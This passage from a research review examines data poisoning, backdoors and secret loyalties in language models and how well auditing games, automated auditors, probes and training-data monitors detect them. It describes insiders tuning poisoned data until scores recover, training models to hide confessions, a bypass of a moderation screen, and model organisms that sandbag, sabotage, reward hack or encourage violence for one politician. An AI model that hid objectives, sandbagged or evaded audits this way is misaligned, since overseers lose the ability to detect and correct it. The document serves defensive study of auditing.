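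Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones that had the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the poisoned examples alone which feature goes with the bad behaviour, but the clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger.

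A reviewer deciding whether to approve a suspicious batch of training data might train a small test model on it and see nothing wrong. The same batch could still plant a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the company's data.

### What an outsider can do, and what takes an insider

The pretraining experiments are the ones described here that an outsider could most plausibly copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. This is more than the 0.1% in Hu's main experiment.

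But both teams put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so neither team tested whether a company's data scanning would filter them out. An outsider also doesn't know when in training the model will see the poisoned documents.

Fine-tuning attacks are mostly open to insiders, contractors and suppliers, and Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of these attacks less than that of poisoning the web. The attacks need very few examples. Bowen's team used 25 to 100, which one employee could write in a few days. An insider can also train a trial model, check whether it learned the behaviour, and try again if it didn't.

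In *Kerkoporta*, planting the backdoor through fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so routine testing might arouse suspicion. Hu's models showed no such drop. A careful insider would see the lower scores before anyone else and could adjust the data until the scores recovered.

A customer who fine-tunes a company's model through its public service has the same kind of control, but normally affects only their own copy. Bowen and colleagues used this kind of access to poison the OpenAI models then available. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on the scale measuring hostility to Biden. OpenAI's moderation system blocked some of the other poisoned models, though the researchers later found a way around it. Most of the OpenAI models didn't learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned.

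### From simple backdoors to loyalties

Of these experiments, the OpenAI tests came closest to a leading company's defences, and they involved a screen for customers' data on models from 2023 and 2024. None of the experiments attacked a frontier model in training while the company's own filters, access controls, safety training and audits were all running. Each layer might stop some attacks that worked in the laboratory. But a frontier model might also learn from fewer examples than a small one, so we can't assume that the laboratory results exaggerate the danger.

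The planted behaviours are also much simpler than those in the coup argument. Gibberish, German, a hateful phrase and a fixed command are convenient to study because a computer can count them. Hu and colleagues say they haven't shown that an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the situation, or subtle flaws tailored to each piece of code, as durably as a fixed string. Lamerton and Roger did plant a loyalty to a politician in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but it was narrow.

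A broad loyalty would be harder to study, even if somebody managed to plant one. Hubinger's team could compare the code a model wrote with and without the trigger, but a model that looks for chances to help the payment firm in everything it does has no trigger to leave out. Researchers would need a clean copy of the model for comparison and a way to decide which of the loyal model's many small choices counted as help. They would also have to distinguish a model that had lost its loyalty in later training from one that was waiting for a better opportunity.

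## Auditing games in which teams search for a hidden objective

Researchers who plant a backdoor can test it directly because they know its trigger, but the people searching in an auditing game don't. One group, usually called the red team, trains a model with a concealed goal, and a second group, called the blue team or auditors, tries to work out what the red team did. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can score the auditors. They can't do that after an audit of an ordinary commercial model, where a clean report could mean that the model is clean or that the search was poor. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

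The organisers also set the affordance level, which is how much the auditors know at the start and which tools they may use. This can decide the result. For example, Lamerton and Roger had no success with simple black-box techniques until they assumed the auditor knew which politician the model favoured.

### The Marks game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) established the format for these games. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective from people who tried to make it confess. Four teams of human researchers investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

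Lamerton and Roger put the success rate of directly interrogating the model in this game at 0% under realistic conditions, but add that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. A sparse autoencoder is a white-box tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can label with a topic or an idea. The auditor still has to infer the model's goal from leads, such as a feature that is active in conversations with no obvious connection to its label.

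Auditors can also search the training data for clues to the hidden objective. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning, so an auditor can look for documents about flattering a grader without guessing the exact words. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, it found that semantic search and interpretability tools (which look inside the model) were the key to winning. An auditor who can only chat with the model has neither. Semantic search also requires the auditor to have the data the attacker used, so it can't help if the attacker swapped the checkpoint.

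Someone who can only converse with the model can still use a few tricks. Marks and colleagues introduced one in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as somebody else. They also had the model continue plain text outside any conversation. Both tricks need more control over the input than an ordinary chat page gives.

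Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but they all audited the same model with the same objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a human team can't play the same game twice because it knows the answer after the first attempt.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, starting fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. One of them, the investigator, chats with the target model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the agent might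 do worse on a new one.

The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, which is much easier than finding an unknown goal. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

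Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this kind of broad search. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the emails, files or software that the target model sees. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the first one fails. A judge model scores each transcript on 36 default measures, including deception of users and self-preservation. Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and found deception and attempts to escape oversight, mostly in rather extreme invented situations.

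Petri depends heavily on its seed instructions. Anthropic concedes that current models aren't very good at inventing strategies from scratch, and that Petri works best with concrete instructions. Seeds about sabotage and shutdown are unlikely to expose a preference for one payment supplier. The scores mean little on their own because they depend on the mix of seeds. They are useful for comparing one model with another, which helps only if the other model is clean.

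These weaknesses matter because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to detect the test.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One game can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms, mostly to compare tools. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours across the models. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and a third writes fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

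The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the rest on 40,000 invented documents describing how the model had shown the behaviour in tests. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team also trained them to keep quiet, again in two ways. The milder method trained models to copy evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods.

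The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. If any of the ten described the planted behaviour, the agent won. Here are the success rates across all the models for some of the tools, each of which the agent had in addition to ordinary chat:

| Tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
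| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper model writing many variants | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The same three conversational tricks did better than chat only when the agent had the helper, partly because the agent neglected them without it. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have asked for plain-text continuations, it never did. The honesty adjustment made results worse because the adjusted models reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Petri's summaries caused a similar problem. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often and pursued ideas, such as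 self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

How the behaviour was planted mattered even more than the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and the milder concealment, but 22.2% on models trained with example conversations and the stronger concealment. In the second group, the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. Plain-text continuation with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours planted through documents with the milder concealment, presumably because a model trained on documents about its own secret will write more of them.

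The engineer in the payment-software example would be in the harder group, because she edits example answers and never writes down what she is teaching. An outsider who floods the web with text describing how a model behaves would leave something easier to find. The comparison is rough, since real attackers could combine the two methods, but it counts against the idea that auditors will catch the insider more easily.

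White-box tools gave mixed results. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, made little difference on models trained on conversations with the milder concealment, and lowered success by three or four percentage points where concealment was strong. They could still help considerably with a particular model. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one run out of 16 using chat alone, and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance that prompted the agent to ask about policy. But it discovered the behaviour in 15 runs using either of two conversational tools. With the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent still asked the wrong questions.

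These results may not fully carry over to real models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning for one narrow purpose changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make their targets easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more diffusely. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* relies on this property in testing two new methods on the same 56 models. One method compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original and isolates the strongest direction of change. A developer has earlier checkpoints to compare, but months of legitimate training separate them from the finished model, and a planted loyalty might be a small part of the difference.

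Anthropic has also reported a less favorable evaluation of interpretability tools. It gave AI predictors transcripts of a target model and let some of them also query the model's internal activity. The three tools tested had each helped in earlier games on fine-tuned models, but none of them beat the transcripts alone. Perhaps the tools mainly detect signs of artificial planting. If so, they would still be useful against an insider who plants a hidden objective by fine-tuning, but not much help against poisoning during pretraining.

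### Red teams that try to win, and clean models that look guilty

Every model in AuditBench had something planted in it, so an agent that accuses every model is always right that something is there, and it isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses about what it is. The Marks game didn't let the red team add clean decoys either, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Their own game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, had both decoys and a red team trying to beat the auditors.

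Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. The red team fine-tuned five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. To win outright, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any other model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

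The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and look at internal activity. They classified only one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three clean models. In the second phase they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They classified two out of five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

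Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes of internal activity did better, but the decoys' double negatives caused false alarms. Training a suspect model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best, and it restored the full ability of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved clean models too, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

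That remedy would be hard to adapt to secret loyalties, because an auditor can demonstrate the correct answer to a maths question, but there is no such answer when a model recommends one payment supplier over another. Taylor and colleagues also say that their study can't support any general estimate of detection rates, because it had only one blue team and ten models, counting an easier trial game. Still, they describe their set-up as representative of a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators, which makes it more relevant to a competent insider than the games in which auditors did well.

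*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The team trained three copies of a Claude Sonnet 4.5 version that knew about Anthropic's internal systems to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. Two other models were benign. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds, with the settings of a real pre-release audit. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every one correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

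The automated part alone would have caught only one of the three. For the other two, the judge model had correctly flagged individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the system averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The user-message trick, or something close to it, would also have exposed one of the saboteurs, but nobody tried it during the game. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," that model continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

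These saboteurs made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the same audit would be much less effective at catching a model that did slightly worse work and made it look like honest error. An auditor would then have to compare average performance across many tasks, which they say their automated agents haven't done effectively. Auditing the engineer's coding assistant would involve the same difficulty.

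False alarms matter more in a company than in a game, because most real models are presumably clean. Suppose an audit flags nine in ten secretly loyal models and one in ten clean ones. If one model in a hundred is secretly loyal, an audit of 1,000 models will flag about nine secretly loyal models and 99 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. The company would then either spend a lot of time investigating clean models or start to ignore its auditors.

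### Whether conversation can be enough

When Casper, Kolt and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), most public audits of leading models by outsiders had been black-box. They argue that auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and a backdoor is designed to lie outside the usual guesses. Queries can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that a model has none. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

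White-box access allows more powerful searches. An auditor can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also disturb the model's internal activity, which may expose a backdoor even if nobody has found its trigger, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant ability comes back. Casper and colleagues add a third category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They think it is especially helpful for investigating data poisoning.

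While lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also concerns performance, and a backdoored model can perform as well as one without a backdoor.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a more careful reply. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. Conversing with the model works for any kind of model, carries less risk than handing over internals, and tests the actual system, so the results are guaranteed to match how it behaves in practice. But that guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried, and a secretly loyal model behaves differently on others. Casper and colleagues also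 think developers can manage the security risk by letting auditors run white-box tests through a controlled interface or inside the company's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit sites.

AuditBench seems to support the black-box side better, since its three most successful tools needed no access to the weights, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. Those tools let the auditor write part of the model's answer or remove the conversation format altogether, which a developer may not allow outsiders to do. An agent confined to ordinary chat found the behaviour about a third of the time. None of the tools searched the training data, although doing so was important in the Marks game. In the sandbagging game, black-box methods failed badly once a red team had trained models specifically against them.

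The argument that conversation can't rule out a backdoor seems right, but the hope that white-box access can is not yet well supported. Casper and colleagues themselves describe interpretability as imperfect and a thorough understanding of large models as an open problem. The strongest case for more access is probably for access to the training data, where an auditor might find the attacker's examples instead of having to guess their effects.

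### Auditing against someone who knows the audit

The players in these games know that a planted behaviour is likely, so they have reason to keep looking after an hour of normal answers. A company's auditors lack that assurance. They also have to check a new model for every other kind of problem, from flattery to dangerous knowledge, before its release date.

Davidson's point that an insider who can read the tests can train a model to pass them applies here too, and anyone can read Petri because it is public. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in AuditBench to resist an automated system that extracts confessions. The stronger version of this training made the models considerably harder to audit, even though the investigator agent asked its own questions. An insider who trained a model against the questions used in the real audit would presumably do better.

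Keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model would help, as would having outsiders write them. Neither measure deals with a model that can tell a test from real use and behaves well until it is certain it is not being tested. Treutlein and colleagues raise this possibility for their own audit, and more realistic scenarios can reduce it but not rule it out.

Even a successful audit might not expose the insider. If the auditors noticed that a coding assistant preferred one payment supplier, the reason might simply be that the supplier is popular in the public code the model learned from. To determine whether someone planted the preference, they would need to find the training examples that produced it and learn who had added them.

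## A test of audits on models loyal to one politician

One of the 14 behaviours planted in AuditBench's models was quietly favouring Russia. In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published an experiment devoted entirely to secret loyalty, using what they describe as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wanted each model to encourage users inclined towards political violence or sabotage that would help one politician, whom the paper calls A. With everyone else, it had to behave like an ordinary assistant and refuse such requests.

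### How well the loyalty took

Before any audits, Lamerton and Roger checked that the models had the loyalty auditors would be looking for. In 200 test conversations with extremists who wanted to help A, each model encouraged the user about 70% of the time. In another 200 conversations that involved A but didn't meet the condition, the models misfired three to five times. They misfired at most once in 100 conversations with extremists who supported a different politician. An AI judge scored the conversations and agreed with human labels on 45 of 50. In all five errors, it wrongly flagged the model's response, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

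A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained only on examples of the loyal behaviour, with none showing when to hold back. It was much less selective, encouraging 39% of the extremists who opposed A and 19% of those who supported someone else, mostly politicians who resembled A. An attacker who leaves out examples of holding back gives testers more chances to notice something wrong.

The loyalty also took far more data than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to train the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence every time. The loyalty needed the whole training file of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. Bowen's team planted simpler behaviours with 100 bad examples or fewer. If loyalties generally need this much data, an insider would have more to hide, though Lamerton and Roger weren't trying to find the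 smallest amount that works.

### What the auditors knew

The audits used five affordance levels. The last column of the table gives the best result from any fixed list of questions on any of the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
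| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 (the ceiling) | Both the condition and the name | 33% |

A company that audits a new model before release is normally at level 1 or 2. It could reach level 4 by guessing the right name from a list of suspects. It would probably need a tip-off, for instance from a colleague of the attacker, to reach level 3 or 5.

Lamerton and Roger call the techniques in the table static because the auditor prepares the questions in advance and doesn't adapt them to the answers. The simplest technique is to ask the model whom it serves. The auditor can also write the start of the model's answer, write the start of a supposedly private scratchpad, have the model continue plain text, or let it write the user's messages too. Each of the five techniques had ten questions, and each model answered every question three times, making 150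 attempts per model at each level.

None of those attempts exposed a loyalty at levels 1 to 3. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a method that works 2% of the time would fail 150 times in a row about once in 20. But a 2% success rate would be of little use to an auditor who also had to recognise the one revealing answer.

A genuine revelation is hard to recognise because models often respond to this kind of questioning with made-up loyalties that satisfy the questioner. The AI judge flagged 106 answers as revelations across all the models and levels, but when the researchers read them, they found that 35 were false. They could discard those because they knew what they had planted, whereas a real auditor would have to investigate them.

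The researchers also set a strict standard for a confession. A model had to name A, give the right condition and describe the right behaviour. If it said it was loyal to A but gave the wrong condition, they counted this as invention. That standard is fair for measuring whether the model revealed the whole secret, but an auditor at level 2 might have found even a half-correct answer useful. So the zeros don't rule out that some answers contained a lead.

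Knowing the politician's name helped a little. The 17% success rate came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. The best technique found the loyalty 10% of the time in the smallest model and 13% in the largest. For all five techniques combined, the rates at level 4 were only 3% to 6%. With 30 attempts per technique, 17% means five successes, which is too few to tell which technique is best. In Lamerton and Roger's first write-up, which used ten attempts per technique, direct questions never worked at level 4.

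The largest model was the easiest to expose at the ceiling, revealing its loyalty in a third of direct interrogations, compared with 7% for the smallest. Perhaps more capable models can better describe what they have learned to do, and the small models may have failed to reveal the loyalty simply because they couldn't describe it. If so, simple questions might work better on a frontier model, unless somebody had also trained it to lie about its loyalty.

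### When an automated auditor tried

Static questions are a weak test, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which adapts its questions during the conversation. They ran it 20 times on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the loyal models were about the same as for the original, clean models. They read the transcripts from levels 1 to 3 themselves and confirmed that the loyalty had never activated.

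The level 3 failure is the most surprising because Petri had information about what kind of user to play, but in 20 conversations it never found the name of the politician that user should support. Giving Petri a list of politicians to try would have turned some of those runs into level 5 audits.

In the ceiling condition, Petri was told to play an angry supporter of A, and the loyal behaviour finally appeared. By the researchers' count, it appeared in 40% of runs with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the clean version of the smallest model did the same thing in 70% of runs. The loyal behaviour is helping with a request that a well-trained model would refuse, and weak models often fail to refuse. The loyal version was trained to refuse such requests from everyone except A's supporters, which may be why it helped less often than the clean one.

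A company that looked only at the smallest models' transcripts would therefore have suspected the wrong one. Even at the ceiling, Petri's automatic scores didn't reliably separate the loyal 7-billion-parameter model from its clean counterpart, although reading the transcripts by hand did show a difference. In the first write-up, which used five runs per model and level, the largest loyal model's scores differed substantially from its clean counterpart's at the ceiling.

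Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, keeping the amount of poisoned data about the same but adding ordinary conversations until the poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. These models encouraged A's extremists in 56% to 65% of the test conversations, but almost never did so when Petri audited them. Even at the ceiling, where Petri knew the whole secret, it brought out the behaviour in three of 20 runs with one model and in none of the 20 runs with each of the other two, so an auditor could have cleared those two.

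### Reading the training data

The defence that worked best in the experiment didn't involve talking to the models at all. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. They then looked at the conversations rated 5:

| Share of data poisoned | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
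|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person who read those 15 conversations would have found nine in which an assistant helps someone plan violence for a politician. Lamerton and Roger point out that there is no innocent reason for such a conversation to be in fine-tuning data, so even one should start a full investigation. It would also give investigators a file to trace back to whoever added it, which a strange answer from a finished model would not.

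These numbers measure how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, so they don't show how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. Together, the three samples would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Because the company only needs to find one, this hardly matters when poisoned conversations are so common.

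Sample size matters a lot when poisoned data is rare. Suppose an insider adds 25 bad conversations to a fine-tuning set of 250,000, so that one in 10,000 is poisoned. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%. Even a monitor that flags every poisoned conversation in its sample would miss the attack about 99% of the time. The company would have to sample about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. At the lowest fraction that Lamerton and Roger tested, a sample of 100 contains one about 96% of the time. Twenty-five examples may be too few to plant a loyalty like the one they tested, but that many have been enough for simpler behaviours.

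The company could have the monitor read everything, which is realistic for fine-tuning data but much harder for the trillions of words in pretraining. The problem would then be false alarms. In each of the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, or roughly 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a set of a million conversations with 100 poisoned ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in 200 flagged conversations would be poisoned.

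This is probably too pessimistic. The harmless conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and the two false alarms in the most diluted set were sexually or otherwise explicit chats that a company might already have removed. A monitor told to look for favouritism towards particular people could also do better than one asked only whether a conversation is concerning.

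The bigger weakness is that the poisoned conversations were blatant. This monitor would give the engineer's payment-software examples a low rating, and a human reader probably would too. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that more sophisticated attackers might evade data monitoring entirely.

### Whether an auditor can check every principal

Auditors did better once they knew the politician's name, so an obvious plan is to try every name on a list of possible principals. Banerjee thinks the list is short enough for this, with about 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 more if it includes technical insiders.

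Lamerton and Roger showed that changing the politician's name can confirm a suspicion. They repeated the ceiling audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of A, and three of Petri's four scores were clearly worse for A. Static questions exposed the loyal behaviour 18% of the time with A's name and 4% to 8% of the time with the others, but with only 50 attempts per name, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

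But the auditor in that test also knew the condition. When Petri was given only the name, A's scores looked like everyone else's. An auditor therefore has to test each principal with each condition, so the number of audits is the number of principals multiplied by the number of conditions. Lamerton and Roger conclude that even a moderately broad search would take too many audits to be practical.

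The work required depends on the length of the lists. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor thinks of 50 conditions and runs Petri 20 times on each combination, the number of runs used in the experiment. Petri's automatic scores were unreliable, so suppose also that someone who works 2,000 hours a year spends five minutes reading each transcript.

| Principals | Combinations | Petri runs | Years of reading for one person |
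|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,250 | 25,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 25,000 | 500,000 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 83 |

Checking 25 principals would take about 12 times as many transcripts per model as Treutlein's team used. A large AI company could afford that if it took the threat seriously. Checking 2,000 would take about 950 times as many for each version of each model. The result for the smallest clean model shows that the auditor would also need a clean model for comparison, which could double the number of runs.

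Some combinations will look suspicious by chance. If the auditor investigates any result that a clean model would produce one time in 20, there will be about 60 false leads among 1,250 combinations and 5,000 among 100,000. A sensible auditor would start with a few runs per combination, repeat only the suspicious ones and have people read only those transcripts. This would greatly reduce the work, but it works only if the loyalty appears often enough to show up in a few runs, so it would probably have missed the diluted models.

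Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely attackers and shortening the list of conditions by grouping similar ones. Auditors might be able to group principals too. The model that had not been trained to hold back was also loyal to politicians who resembled A, so an auditor could test one person from each political camp before trying individuals. This fails if the attacker has trained the model to distinguish between similar politicians.

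So the claim that possible principals are few enough to check holds for the shortest list, if the auditor can also guess the condition that activates the loyalty. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions. A loyalty might activate when a user works at a certain ministry, writes about a merger or mentions an election. An auditor who leaves out the right condition can use all 25,000 runs on a loyal model without detecting the loyalty.

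The calculation also assumes a narrow loyalty. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a model that pursues its principal's interests all the time has no fixed trigger to reverse-engineer. An auditor of such a model would not have to guess at conditions, which would remove the factor of 50. But each run might show only a slight preference, and 20 runs could be far too few to detect it.

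### What the experiment leaves out

Even the largest of these models is small, and Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so the results provide little direct evidence about a frontier model in 2026. Audits of a frontier model could do worse or better than these did. A more capable model might hide a loyalty better, but the largest of the three was the easiest to expose when the auditor knew everything.

The models in this test have an unusual loyalty, which is to help violent extremists who support one particular politician. This should be easier to catch than slightly slanted advice, because most companies already test whether their models help violent extremists, and anyone who saw such help would recognise it as wrong. But testers rarely pose as extremists who support a particular politician, so they may have few chances to see it.

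Another limitation is that the models were less loyal outside the test conversations. They encouraged A's extremists about 70% of the time in the test conversations, but only 40% to 50% of the time in conversations that Petri invented. Some audits may therefore have failed because training hadn't made the models fully loyal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could close this gap, which would make the model more dangerous but also give auditors more to find.

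Other model organisms have the same problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a comparison of 13 AuditBench models with an unaltered Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the conversations designed to bring it out, and much more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven of the 13 passed. An auditor who finds nothing may be right if the model rarely shows its planted behaviour.

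Lamerton and Roger also ran no white-box tests, although they expect these to do better. In the version listed by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they conclude that developers will probably need white-box audits and monitoring of the training data as well as conversations with the model.

### Later work on loyal models

Other people have since audited the same or similar models, mostly in short projects whose results need confirmation. *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* gave Lamerton and Roger's smallest model more ways to help the politician. Static questions still revealed nothing at levels 1 to 3. At level 4 they exposed the widened model 19% of the time and the original 10%, and at the ceiling the rates were 21% and 17%. A model that helps in more ways may be easier to catch, but these differences are small, and the project relied on an AI judge that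 the paper describes as probably its weakest part.

In the project's tests, the original model held back for the wrong politician only 74% of the time, rather than 99%. The project used different conversations and prompts, so how selective a loyalty looks may depend heavily on who writes the test.

Detection may also depend on the principal. *Secret-loyalty model organisms* includes ten models of 1.5 billion parameters that slant their answers on a narrow topic towards a country, a company, an AI executive, a political leader or an ideology. The highest black-box detection rate for each model ranged from 20% for two of the countries to 80% for one of the companies. Every figure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few attempts per model, so the results are weak evidence that corporate loyalties are easier to find.

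Lamerton has also released test models for a public detection challenge. According to the description of one, *sl-organism-c-7b*, participants are to determine whether it has a secret loyalty and, if so, what activates it. This is closer to a real audit than a test in which everyone already knows that the model has a secret loyalty.

In July 2026, a participant in a related weekend contest run by the research organisation Apart Research audited another of the released models. According to *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, the model denied any loyalty when asked. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the organisation's name. The model recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. This method could work on the engineer's coding assistant, because it doesn't require the model to confess or give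 an obviously bad answer. But a clean model may also have reasons to treat two companies differently, so the auditor would have to run the same comparison on a clean model.

Another contest entry, *r2_rep* (2026), shows how such comparisons can go wrong. It is a model from the project *One-Sided Gates*, whose models favour an invented software vendor depending on the user's industry. Comparing requests that mention a relevant industry with requests that mention none, the natural test for an auditor, detected this conditional preference in only one of four sets of models. Including requests that mention irrelevant industries revealed it in all four, because the models had mostly learned when to stop favouring the vendor. The project also found that adding one clause about the user's needs could shift a vendor's share of recommendations by about 40 percentage points in a model with no loyalty.

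White-box results are much better, but they depend on knowledge an auditor may not have. *LoyalLens* trained pairs of small models, one loyal to a fictional principal and one clean, and used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell them apart. The probe did this perfectly, even on prompts unrelated to the principal. But the training data for the two models in a pair differed by only about 120 words or word fragments in the answers. A company could build such a closely matched clean model only if it already knew which examples to change. The probe for one principal also failed on models loyal to another, so an auditor would still have to guess the principal.

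An auditor might instead use a probe to detect lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, none of them Lamerton and Roger's. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denials of its real goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. On five of the eight models, they scored between 90% and 99.7% on a scale where 50% is guessing. But each model had its own probe, so an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would first need examples of it lying and telling the truth about its goals. The method also depends on the model knowing that it has a hidden goal, which a small model may not know if it has merely learned to treat one politician's supporters differently.

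## Scanning training data and model files

Lamerton and Roger caught their own poisoned conversations by having a model read a sample of the training data, but the conversations were blatant and made up at least 3% of the data. Pretraining datasets are far larger, and poison can make up a far smaller share of them. Nobody can read all of that data, so a company has to filter it automatically before training or look for signs of tampering in the finished weights.

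### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne work through an example to show how much poison could get past a good filter. They start from the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. At 1,150 tokens each, these come to about 287,000 tokens. A filter that catches 99.9% of poison lets through one poisoned document in 1,000, so an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant

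250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000 documents,

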